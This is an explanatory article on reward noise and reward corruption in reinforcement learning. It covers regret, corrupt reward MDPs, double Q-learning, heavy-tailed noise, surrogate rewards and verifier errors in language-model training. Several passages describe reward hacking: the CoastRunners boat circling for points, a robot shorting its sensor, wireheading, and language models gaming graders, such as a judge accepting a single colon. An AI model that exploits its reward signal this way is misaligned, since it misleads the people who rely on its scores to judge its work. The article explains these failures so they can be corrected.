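# Reward noise and reward corruption in reinforcement learning

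## Rewards, policies and the ways a reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that a person enters by hand or another program computes from sensor data, a game score or a set of tests, and either source can get it wrong. Reward noise is random error that occurs anew each time the agent receives a reward. Reward corruption is error tied to a particular state of the environment or kind of output, and it recurs whenever the agent returns to that state or produces that kind of output. The difference matters because an agent can often learn well despite a lot of noise but fail almost completely because of one corrupt state.

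### The agent and its environment

At each step, a robot that cleans a house is in some state (its position, its battery charge, the dirt in each room) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A policy, usually written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and the robot learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) formally states the aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The sum is an expectation because chance may affect both what the robot does and what happens next.

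The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot is more likely to stall when it hasn't charged for a long time, the battery level must be part of the state.

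Some tasks never end, and then the sum of rewards can be infinite, which makes it useless for comparing policies. The usual remedy is discounting. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and the total is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a constant reward has a finite discounted total whenever γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Theorists often use a simpler total, the cumulative reward, which is the sum of undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps.

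Regret is the cumulative reward of the best policy for an environment, one that knows the environment from the outset, minus the cumulative reward of the policy under study. Suppose the robot spends its first 100 steps finding its way around and earns 0.2 a step where the best policy would earn 0.9. Its regret is then 70. If it acts perfectly from then on, its total regret stays at 70 and its average regret per step shrinks towards zero, a sign of successful learning. Designers rarely know which environment the agent will meet, so theorists also use worst-case regret, the largest regret over a class of environments.

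### True reward and observed reward

All of this assumes a single reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish the true reward R, which the designers intend, from the observed reward R̂, which the agent receives. Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, is an ordinary MDP with an added function that turns true rewards into observed ones. The agent learns from R̂ alone, but its regret is calculated from R. The true reward need not exist as a number anywhere. Nobody has a formula for "clean", for example, so the robot's designers use something a sensor can measure instead.

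A small experiment in the same paper shows how much observed and true reward can differ. The agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile has a true reward of 0.9. Another is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and empty tiles give 0.1. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, for a million steps in each of 100 runs. It settled on the corrupt tile. Its average observed reward was 0.923, so the training would have looked successful to anyone who watched only the observed reward, but its average true reward was 0.0085. Staying on the good tile would have given 0.9 a step, so the regret was about 0.89 a step.

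### Three kinds of error

How much damage an error does depends on what happens to it when the agent comes back to the same state and takes another reading. Statisticians separate two quantities here. The bias of a reading is its expected value minus the true value. Its variance is the expected squared distance between the reading and its own expected value, in other words its scatter. If the agent averages n independent readings, the expected squared error of the average is

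bias² + variance / n

so that more visits shrink the scatter and leave the bias where it was.

The mildest error is *mean-zero noise*, which is drawn anew on every visit to a state and averages to zero. A dirt sensor whose electronics jitter up as often as down produces it. *Biased noise* is also drawn anew on every visit, but its average is not zero. For example, a tired supervisor might press "good" for a dirty room more often than "bad" for a clean one. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) describes this kind of misreporting with a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each observed reward given each true reward. The hardest of the three is *fixed corruption*, in which a state returns the same wrong reward on every visit.

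The table uses invented numbers for one state with a true reward of 0.5. The error is always 0.3 in size. Mean-zero noise adds or subtracts it with equal probability, biased noise adds it three times out of four, and fixed corruption always adds it.

| Kind of error | Readings on eight visits | Average after 4 | Average after 8 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-zero noise | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
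| Biased noise | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Fixed corruption | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Every reading differs from the true reward by exactly 0.3, so the three errors are equally bad on a single visit. After 100 visits, the average of the readings is typically off by 0.03 under mean-zero noise, by about 0.15 under biased noise, and still by 0.3 under fixed corruption.

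Biased noise leaves the agent with a reward estimate that is 0.15 too high, and the agent can't detect the error from the readings alone. This often does little harm, because adding 0.15 to the reward in every state doesn't change how the states rank. In a task that never ends, it raises the discounted total of every policy by the same 0.15/(1 − γ), so the best policy is still the best. The argument fails if the agent can end the task early, because a constant bonus per step then rewards it for prolonging the task. An engineer who knows the error rates can also correct for them.

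Repeated readings cannot reveal fixed corruption. They agree perfectly, so this state looks like the most reliable of the three, and an uncorrupted state with a true reward of 0.8 would produce the same row. Everitt and colleagues call the states in ordinary reinforcement learning self-observing, meaning that the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. No reading from another state can therefore contradict the false one. Because the error differs from state to state, it can also make a worthless state appear better than a good one.

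Real errors do not always fit neatly into one class. A loose wire might inflate the reward on half of the robot's visits to one damp room. The error varies randomly from visit to visit, but averaging removes only this variation and leaves a bias specific to that room, so for learning it counts as corruption. After enough visits, errors matter only if their averages differ between states with the same true reward.

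### The four examples of 2017

Everitt and colleagues open their paper with four cases, of which only the boat race actually happened and the other three are hypothetical. They chose only cases of fixed corruption because they wanted to study the problem that remains when the observed reward is a biased guide to the true one. Most reinforcement learning methods already allow for a noisy reward.

The boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress along it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going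 the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Averaging over more laps would not remove this error, because it isn't random. Lap after lap scores well without bringing the boat nearer to the finish. The score counter worked as its programmers had built it, so "corruption" in this sense covers a bad choice of reward as well as a broken one. DeepMind (2020) describes the same case as reward shaping gone wrong. Shaping means adding small rewards on the way to a goal to make it easier to learn, and here the added rewards changed which policy was best.

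In the second case, a house robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor or overflows a memory buffer. The sensor may be perfectly accurate elsewhere in the house, but in the shower the observed reward is 1 whatever the true reward is. This is the clearest example of an error tied to a state.

The third agent takes control of its own reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward, a behaviour known as wireheading. The authors model this as a set of states in which the agent controls the channel and the observed reward differs greatly from the true reward. This is also fixed corruption, though the fit is looser. The authors assume that the corruption in a given state never changes, and they leave open the case where the agent's own actions alter it.

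In the last case, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives no reward signal and learns what is valuable by watching a person who knows the true reward. The error can then be in the agent's evidence about the reward. If the agent misreads the person's action in one state the same way every time, it will overrate that state. A later example in the paper has two states. Whenever the agent lets the person act in state 2, it perceives the person choosing the action that favours state 2. The person may prefer state 2, or may prefer state 1 and act accordingly while the agent misperceives the action in state 2. The example sets the transition probabilities so that the movements between the states would be the same either way. An agent that considers correct perception more likely than faulty perception will stay in state 2 forever, and if the person actually prefers state 1,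 its regret will be the maximum possible.

### Verifiers

In 2017 these were mostly concerns about robots and games, but training language models has since made them an everyday engineering problem. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on large numbers of automatically scored tasks. The model writes an answer, a verifier (a program or model) scores it, often as 1 or 0, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The verifier's score is the observed reward. The true reward is whether the answer does what the designers wanted, and the question and answer together serve as the state.

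*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes three main types of checker. Answer checkers compare a final answer with a key. Execution-based checkers execute the response, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the response. Any of them can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). The rates of these errors are usually written ρ+ and ρ−, respectively.

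Many of these errors are systematic. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a checker that compares strings of characters. If the key reads (6 − e²)/(6e²), the checker may reject the equivalent answer 1/e² − 1/6, and it will do so every time. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. Language models acting as judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random from systematic errors, much like the distinction between noise and corruption. They call an error random if, given whether the answer is correct, it does not depend on the question or the response, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to exploit only the systematic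 errors, for example by producing the keyword.

The property can be incidental. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI had trained the models for an optional "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage that personality tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. The corruption is tied to a kind of output, but only as a tendency. The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where that reward had never applied.

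In a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on environments for this kind of training. They interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build such environments, who consistently named resistance to reward hacking, meaning models that game the grader, as their top quality criterion. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen language models, argues that for programming agents it has become harder to check a solution reliably than to generate one. It also argues that a verifier can only approximate what people intend, and that training widens the gap because a model that gets better at earning the observed reward also gets better at finding where that reward differs from the true one.

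## Noise that averages to zero

Mean-zero noise is the one kind of error that leaves the agent's task as it was. Write the observed reward at step t as r̂ₜ = rₜ + εₜ, where rₜ is the true reward and εₜ is a random error with an expected value of zero in every state and for every action. The expected discounted total of a policy is then

E[Σ γᵗ r̂ₜ] = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] + Σ γᵗ E[εₜ] = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

because every term of the middle sum is zero. This holds for every policy, so the policies keep their ranking and the best one is still the best. Biased noise carries no such guarantee. The errors also have to average to zero in each state separately, because errors that cancel only over the whole house still leave a bias in each room.

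What mean-zero noise costs is time, because the agent needs more experience to find the best policy.

### The price in samples

The variances of independent errors add, so if each reading has standard deviation σ, the sum of n readings has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard deviation of the average is therefore σ/√n, and halving this standard deviation takes four times as many readings.

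Now let the agent choose between two actions whose true values differ by Δ, with n readings of each. The difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/n. The agent will usually rank the actions correctly once Δ is at least two standard deviations of that difference, which means

n ≥ 8σ²/Δ²

Suppose the cleaning robot compares two routes with true rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, and bell-shaped noise gives each reading a standard deviation of 0.3. To reduce its chance of preferring the worse route to about 2 percent, the robot needs 8 × 0.09/0.01 = 72 readings per route. After four readings per route, the chance is 32 percent. If the true rewards differed by 0.05 instead of 0.1, the robot would need 288 readings per route to reach the same 2 percent.

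Greater certainty requires relatively few extra readings. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, study the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions, with no changing state to track. For bell-shaped noise, they note, the average of n readings exceeds the true mean by more than √(2σ² log(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. The number of readings needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with log(1/δ), so cutting the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles the number of readings.

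An agent that learns while it acts loses Δ, the difference between the two actions' average rewards, each time it tries the worse action. It has to try that action about (log T)/Δ² times in T rounds, so its regret grows like (log T)/Δ. When Δ is small, the agent needs more tries to tell the actions apart but loses less reward on each mistake.

Tasks with many steps are harder because every step adds noise to the total. If the errors are independent, their discounted sum has a variance of σ²/(1 − γ²). With σ = 0.3, the standard deviation of this sum is 0.69 when γ is 0.9 and 2.13 when γ is 0.99.

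### Why the largest of several noisy estimates is too high

Errors in both directions cancel when an algorithm averages rewards, but not when it takes a maximum, as many learning algorithms also do. Suppose two actions each have a true value of 0.5, and a single reading of either is independently 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Each reading is right on average. The larger of the two is 0.8 unless both are 0.2, which happens a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. An agent that used the larger reading as its estimate of the best action's value would overestimate that value by 0.15 on average.

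The overestimate comes from selection, because an action is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The overestimate grows with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if m actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

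Choosing among equally good actions does no harm in itself. The trouble starts when an algorithm uses the inflated maximum to value something else, as Q-learning does. After taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r̂ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the action's long-run value, α is a step size between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If the maximum in s′ is 0.15 too high and γ is 0.9, the update pulls the estimate for s towards a number that is 0.135 too high. Taking the maximum in s adds a bias of its own, and the next update passes both to the state before it. Where a state leads back to itself and every maximum adds 0.15, the overestimate settles at 0.15 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 1.35, nine times the original bias.

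*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tests Q-learning on roulette. The player can walk away with nothing or choose from 170 bets, each of which costs a dollar and leads back to the same table. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. The randomness comes from the wheel rather than a faulty sensor, but it affects learning in the same way as mean-zero noise. After 100,000 trials, each updating every action once, Q-learning with a step size of 1/n valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a step size of 1/n^0.8, which shrinks more slowly, the estimates were about $9.60. An agent acting on either set of estimates would keep betting rather than walk away.

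Q-learning eventually reaches the correct values if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, because the noise in its estimates and the resulting bias both shrink to zero. The roulette result shows that this can take a long time. Until then, the harm depends on how the overestimates are distributed across states. If they were equal everywhere, the agent would still choose correctly. But they tend to be larger in states with more actions or noisier rewards, so mean-zero noise temporarily produces an error tied to particular states, much as corruption does.

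### Double Q-learning and its price

Van Hasselt's remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and value it with another. Double Q-learning keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and uses each experience to update only one of them, picked at random. To update Q_A, it finds the action a* with the highest value in s′ according to Q_A, then uses Q_B(s′, a*) in place of the maximum. Updates to Q_B swap the roles of the two tables. A reward that was high by chance may have made a* look best in Q_A, but Q_B was updated from different experiences, so there is no reason to expect it to overestimate a* too.

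When the actions are not equally good, the estimate can be too low on average, because the first table sometimes chooses a worse action and the second then values that action accurately. The average estimate is never too high, and Van Hasselt proves that it is below the true maximum whenever there is any chance of choosing an inferior action. The table below shows the result for two actions with readings that are off by 0.3 in either direction.

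| Method | True values 0.5 and 0.5 | True values 0.5 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Larger of two single readings | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Average two readings of each action, take the larger average | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Choose with one reading, value with the other | 0.50 | 0.475 |

In the roulette test, double Q-learning approached the true values much faster and showed no significant underestimation. The results were more mixed in a small grid world, where each step gave a random reward of −12 or +10 and reaching the goal gave 5. Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning there, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate. An agent can therefore make better choices without having accurate value estimates. Double Q-learning can also underestimate values by a large amount in some problems, and *Regularized Q-learning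 through Robust Averaging* (2024) points out that the user has no way to adjust this bias. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the smallest of several estimates before maximising, and the user can adjust the bias by changing the number of estimates.

Reward noise is only one source of overestimation. DQN is a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that it produced large overestimates even on Atari games with no randomness, because of the network's approximation errors. In some games, scores fell just as the overestimates began to rise sharply. Their fix, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network to estimate the chosen action's value.

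However, an older copy shares many of the original's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured Double DQN on 57 Atari games in *Deep Double Q-learning* and found that it still overestimated in all but one. They then trained two value functions in one network, each evaluating the actions the other chose. This reduced the overestimation in 42 games and raised the score in 47. Two separate networks reduced it further, often to the point of underestimation, but their overall gain over Double DQN was 23 percent, compared with 31 percent for the shared network. The benefit of sharing layers evidently outweighed the harm from the remaining bias.

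### Heavy tails

The formula for the number of samples assumes that σ is finite, and the claim that greater certainty takes few extra samples assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Financial prices and computer network delays often violate the second assumption and sometimes the first. Statisticians call their distributions heavy-tailed.

The average of many noisy rewards can be far from the true mean when large rewards are rare. In an example based on a construction by Bubeck and colleagues, an action gives a reward of 100 with probability 1 in 10,000 and 0 otherwise. The reward has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of about 0.1. That average is 0 in 99 percent of cases, which is close to the mean, but in the other 1 percent it is at least 1, about ten standard deviations too high. With normally distributed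 noise, an error that large would practically never happen.

If the noise is known only to have finite variance, the number of readings that guarantees a given accuracy for the ordinary average grows with 1/δ, where δ is the risk of missing that accuracy. With light-tailed noise, it grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent therefore takes ten times as many readings, compared with 1.5 times as many for light-tailed noise. This is a serious problem for a long-running agent, which makes so many comparisons that it must keep the risk of error in each one very small.

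Two other kinds of average restore the logarithm. The *truncated mean* replaces any reading above a threshold with zero and raises the threshold as readings accumulate. This introduces a bias that shrinks as the threshold rises. The *median of means* splits the readings into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If three blocks average 0.4, 0.5 and 40, the median is 0.5, while the ordinary average of all the readings would be 13.6. One extreme value can distort only its own block's average, and the chance that half of the blocks have inaccurate averages falls exponentially with the number of blocks.

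With either method, Bubeck and colleagues obtain a regret of order (log T)/Δ assuming only finite variance, the same order as for bell-shaped noise. They also treat noise with infinite variance, assuming only that the expected value of |X|^(1+κ) is finite for some κ between 0 and 1. The error of an estimate from n readings then shrinks like n^(−κ/(1+κ)). For κ = 0.5, the error shrinks with the cube root of n instead of the square root, so halving it takes eight times as many readings instead of four. The regret rises to (log T)/Δ^(1/κ), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on Δ. The truncated mean is quick to update, but the user must supply a bound on how heavy the tails are.

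Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, carried these averages over to tasks with many states. They started from UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a margin of error around each estimated reward and transition probability and plans for the most favourable environment within those margins. If it uses the ordinary average with valid margins, the margins for the rewards widen over time until the agent explores at random. With a robust average in its place, the regret over T steps is of order

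D·S·√(A·T) + (S·A·T)^(1/(1+κ))

up to logarithmic factors, where S and A count the states and actions and D measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. The first term comes from learning the transitions and the second from learning the rewards. Theorists usually treat the rewards as the easy part, but for κ below 1 the second term grows faster and eventually dominates. Zhuang and Sui's version of Q-learning uses truncation, since a median of means would require going back over the whole history at each step. It resembles the common practice of clipping rewards to a fixed range, except that the limit rises with the number of visits.

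None of this helps if the noise has tails so heavy that its mean doesn't exist. Such noise can't be mean-zero, and *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) points out that truncated means and medians of means both lose their guarantees. The paper proposes a mean of medians instead.

### Learning an estimate of the reward

An agent can also average rewards before using them to update its value estimates. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to predict the reward and updated the value function with the prediction instead of the reward just received. In a small task with a table of states, the prediction is the average of the N rewards seen so far in the same situation, which reduces the variance of the reward noise to 1/N of its original value. A network can also pool rewards from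 similar states.

They tested this on four simulated robots with ten runs each, adding Gaussian noise to every reward. On average, the method scored 29 percent higher than the better of two standard methods at a noise level of σ = 0.1, and 176 percent higher at σ = 0.4. Much of the second average comes from one robot, HalfCheetah, which gained 494 percent, while the robot arm Reacher gained 25 percent. Without noise, the method scored 8 percent worse, presumably because its predictions introduced errors and there was no noise to remove.

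The Atari results show how much mean-zero noise can hurt learning in practice. In Breakout, a standard algorithm scored 252 without noise and 7 with noise of σ = 0.4, even though the noise did not change the best policy. With predicted rewards, it scored 271 without noise and 210 with it. In Pong, neither version learned to play at the same noise level.

The prediction network learns the average observed reward, so it removes scatter but keeps any bias. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) criticize the method for this, noting that it assumes errors leave the best policy unchanged. Their own method predicts the whole distribution of observed rewards, so it can also handle some errors that change the best policy.

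### When added noise helps

Despite these costs, some researchers add noise on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* reported that agents sometimes did better with noisy rewards that had been corrected than with the true ones, and conjectured that the noise made the agents explore more. Two papers from 2025 later tested the idea directly.

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, added Gaussian noise to every reward and steadily reduced it to zero during training. They argue that noisy rewards push the policy in varying directions, so the agent tries behaviour it would otherwise miss. They tested nine simulated robot tasks, each in two versions, one that gave frequent rewards for progress and one that rewarded only success, and ran every method five times. The results for HandBlock, a task in which a robot hand manipulates a block, were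 as follows.

| Method | Reward only for success | Frequent rewards |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard algorithm | 0.3 | 56.0 |
| SAC with added noise | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| PPO, another standard algorithm | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| PPO with added noise | 60.3 | 82.0 |
| NovelD, which pays a bonus for unfamiliar states | 70.6 | 95.7 |

The largest gains came where the standard algorithms had learned almost nothing. An agent that never succeeds receives the same reward whatever it does, so almost any disturbance to that reward helps. NovelD did even better, and similar methods usually needed fewer steps, though they need more computation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that random noise works poorly when success is extremely rare or takes a very long sequence of actions.

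Language models face a similar problem when a verifier scores answers as 0 or 1. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small random number to each reward, typically between −0.05 and 0.05. With bell-shaped noise of the same spread, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 89.1 to 90.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 48.0 to 52.6 percent on the harder MATH set. The model trained with noise performed better after 1,000 steps than the model trained without it did after 9,000.

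The noise contains no information about which answers are right. Wei and colleagues prove that it leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and only adds variance, but their proof treats the noise before the division by the standard deviation. When all the answers in a group get the same score, the noise is the only source of variation, so dividing by its own standard deviation scales it up to full size, however small it was. The model then takes a normal-sized step in a random direction. These steps cancel out on average, but each one moves the model away from where it was stuck. Consistent with this, the noise made no visible difference when a reward model that gave continuous scores replaced the 0-or-1 rewards, since continuous scores rarely tie. Because earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models, Wei and colleagues also tested Llama and Mistral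 models and again found gains.

These results are consistent with the damage in Breakout when the size of the noise is compared with the differences the agent has to detect. Romoff and colleagues added noise at every step throughout training, in a game where most steps earn nothing. Ma and colleagues used noise that fades out. Wei and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by 1, so 8σ²/Δ² is below 0.01 and a single reading is enough to tell them apart. When they made the noise ten times larger, accuracy fell.

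## Random misreporting of rewards and how to correct it

When the true and observed rewards are always 0 or 1, random misreporting cannot be mean-zero noise. An error can only raise a true reward of 0 or lower a true reward of 1, so all errors in a given state have the same sign. The noise is therefore biased, and averaging does not remove the bias. An engineer who knows how often each error occurs can remove it exactly, but needs more samples.

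### What misreporting does to the expected reward

A confusion matrix C has one row for each true reward and one column for each observed reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, the false positive rate ρ+ and the false negative rate ρ− determine all four entries.

| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True 0 | 1 − ρ+ | ρ+ |
| True 1 | ρ− | 1 − ρ− |

The expected observed reward is ρ+ if the true reward r is 0, and 1 − ρ− if r is 1. With J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, the second value equals ρ+ + J, so one formula covers both cases:

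E[r̂ | r] = ρ+ + J·r

Statisticians call J Youden's index and use it to rate diagnostic tests. It is 1 if the reports are always right and 0 if they are unrelated to the truth. It is also the determinant of C, since (1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−) − ρ+ρ− = J.

In a bandit problem, an action that succeeds with probability p has an expected observed reward of ρ+ + Jp. The constant ρ+ is the same for every action, so the expected observed rewards of two actions differ by J times the true difference. Actions therefore keep their ranking if J is positive, have equal expected observed rewards if J is 0, and reverse their ranking if J is negative. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues use J to study when verifier noise slows a language model's learning and when the noise reverses it.

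A smaller difference takes more readings to detect. Suppose two actions succeed 55 and 45 percent of the time, with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.5, so J = 0.4. Their observed success rates are 32 and 28 percent. An agent needs 198 readings of each action for the expected difference to reach two standard deviations if rewards are reported accurately, and 1,048 with this misreporting.

The ranking of actions is guaranteed to stay the same only if the error rates are the same for every action. Suppose there are no false negatives, but the false positive rate ρ+ is 0.1 for an action that succeeds 50 percent of the time and 0.5 for one that succeeds 30 percent of the time. Their expected observed rewards are 0.55 and 0.65, so the worse action appears better.

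### When episodes differ in length

The constant ρ+ is harmless in a bandit problem, but it acts as a bonus for every extra step in a task the agent can end early.

Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and the discount rate is 0.99. Let ρ+ be 0.1. An agent next to the goal can step onto it for an expected observed reward of at most 1. If it wanders forever instead, it observes an average reward of 0.1 per step, which gives a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. An agent that maximises observed reward will therefore avoid the goal, even though the true value of wandering is 0.

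Even an almost perfectly accurate reward signal can lead to the wrong policy. Wandering appears to be worth 100ρ+, so it beats the goal whenever more than 1 percent of the zeros are misreported as ones. At that threshold, with no false negatives, J is still 0.99.

### The surrogate reward

The remedy in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* is to replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward whose expected value equals the true one. For a reward of 0 or 1, this means finding a value u₀ to use when the agent observes 0 and a value u₁ to use when it observes 1. They must satisfy

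(1 − ρ+)u₀ + ρ+u₁ = 0

ρ−u₀ + (1 − ρ−)u₁ = 1

The solution is u₀ = −ρ+/J and u₁ = (1 − ρ+)/J. Equivalently, the agent subtracts ρ+ from each observed reward and divides the result by J.

In the goal example, let ρ− be 0.5. An observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.4 = −0.25. The average corrected reward is then 0.1 × 2.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0 for an ordinary step and 0.5 × 2.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 1 for the goal. Wandering forever again has an expected total of 0, so the agent does best to go to the goal.

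The same idea works for any finite set of reward values. If R is the list of true values, the surrogates are C⁻¹R, provided C is invertible. With three or more values, misreporting can change which action looks best, even in a bandit. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and a sensor reports a true 2 as 0 60 percent of the time but makes no other errors. An action that always earns 2 then has an average observed reward of 0.8 and looks worse than one that always earns 1. The correction replaces an observed 2 with 5 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, which restores the average to 0.4 × 5 = 2.

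The paper proves that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the correct values under the usual conditions. However, surrogate rewards have higher variance, and the paper's upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/det(C)², which is about 6 when J is 0.4. This is close to the factor of 5.3 in the bandit example, where the agent needed the extra readings without applying any correction. The correction increases the differences between actions and the noise by the same factor, so the need for extra samples comes from the misreporting itself.

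With many reward levels, the bound can be far too pessimistic. If there are 17 levels and each reward has a 30 percent chance of changing to one of the other 16 at random, the determinant is about 0.002, so the bound grows by a factor of more than 200,000. However, the expected observed reward in this case is a constant plus 0.68 times the true reward, so the correction multiplies the variance of an observed reward by only 1/0.68², or about 2.2.

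### How well the correction worked

The paper's experiments include CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. The researchers randomly changed some of these rewards to −1. The table gives average scores for Q-learning and for dueling DQN, a variant of DQN.

| Algorithm and share of rewards flipped | Observed rewards | Surrogate, known rates | Surrogate, estimated rates |
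|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 |
| Q-learning, 30% | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 |
| Q-learning, 70% | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| Dueling DQN, 10% | 187.8 | 181.4 | 185.6 |
| Dueling DQN, 30% | 168.6 | 198.7 | 200.0 |
| Dueling DQN, 70% | 11.8 | 195.2 | 191.3 |

With 10 or 30 percent of the rewards flipped, the average reward per step is still positive (0.8 or 0.4), so balancing the pole remains the best policy and the correction makes a modest difference. With 70 percent flipped, the average is −0.4, so an agent that maximises the observed reward should drop the pole as soon as possible. Dueling DQN came close to doing so.

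When the researchers averaged recent rewards without using surrogate rewards, much as Romoff and colleagues had proposed for mean-zero noise, the CartPole agents generally failed to find the best policy. Adding averaging to the surrogate rewards sped up learning in several cases.

The researchers also trained PPO on five Atari games. At an error rate of 10 percent, surrogate rewards raised the average score by 70 percent with known error rates and by 85 percent with estimated ones. At 30 percent, the gains were 120 and 81 percent, respectively. Results varied greatly between games. With estimated rates and 30 percent errors, the score in Carnival rose from 920 to 4,094, while in Seaquest it fell from 409 to 262.

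### Estimating the error rates

The agent usually has to estimate the confusion matrix from the rewards it observes. The method in the paper starts by assuming that there are no errors and stores the observed rewards for each state-action pair. Once it has enough, it takes the most frequent reward for each pair as the true one. It then counts how often the observed rewards differ from these presumed true rewards, pools the counts over all pairs, and uses the resulting matrix to compute the surrogates. It repeats the estimate as the agent gathers more rewards. In a small test task, the method tracked error rates that changed during training because it discarded old observations.

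This works only if the true reward is deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always earns the same true reward. Suppose an action's observed reward is 1 on 30 percent of visits. The action might truly succeed 30 percent of the time with no misreporting, or it might never succeed and have a false positive rate of 0.3. Both explanations predict the same observations, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the true reward is deterministic, it is either always 0 or always 1, and the variation must come from errors.

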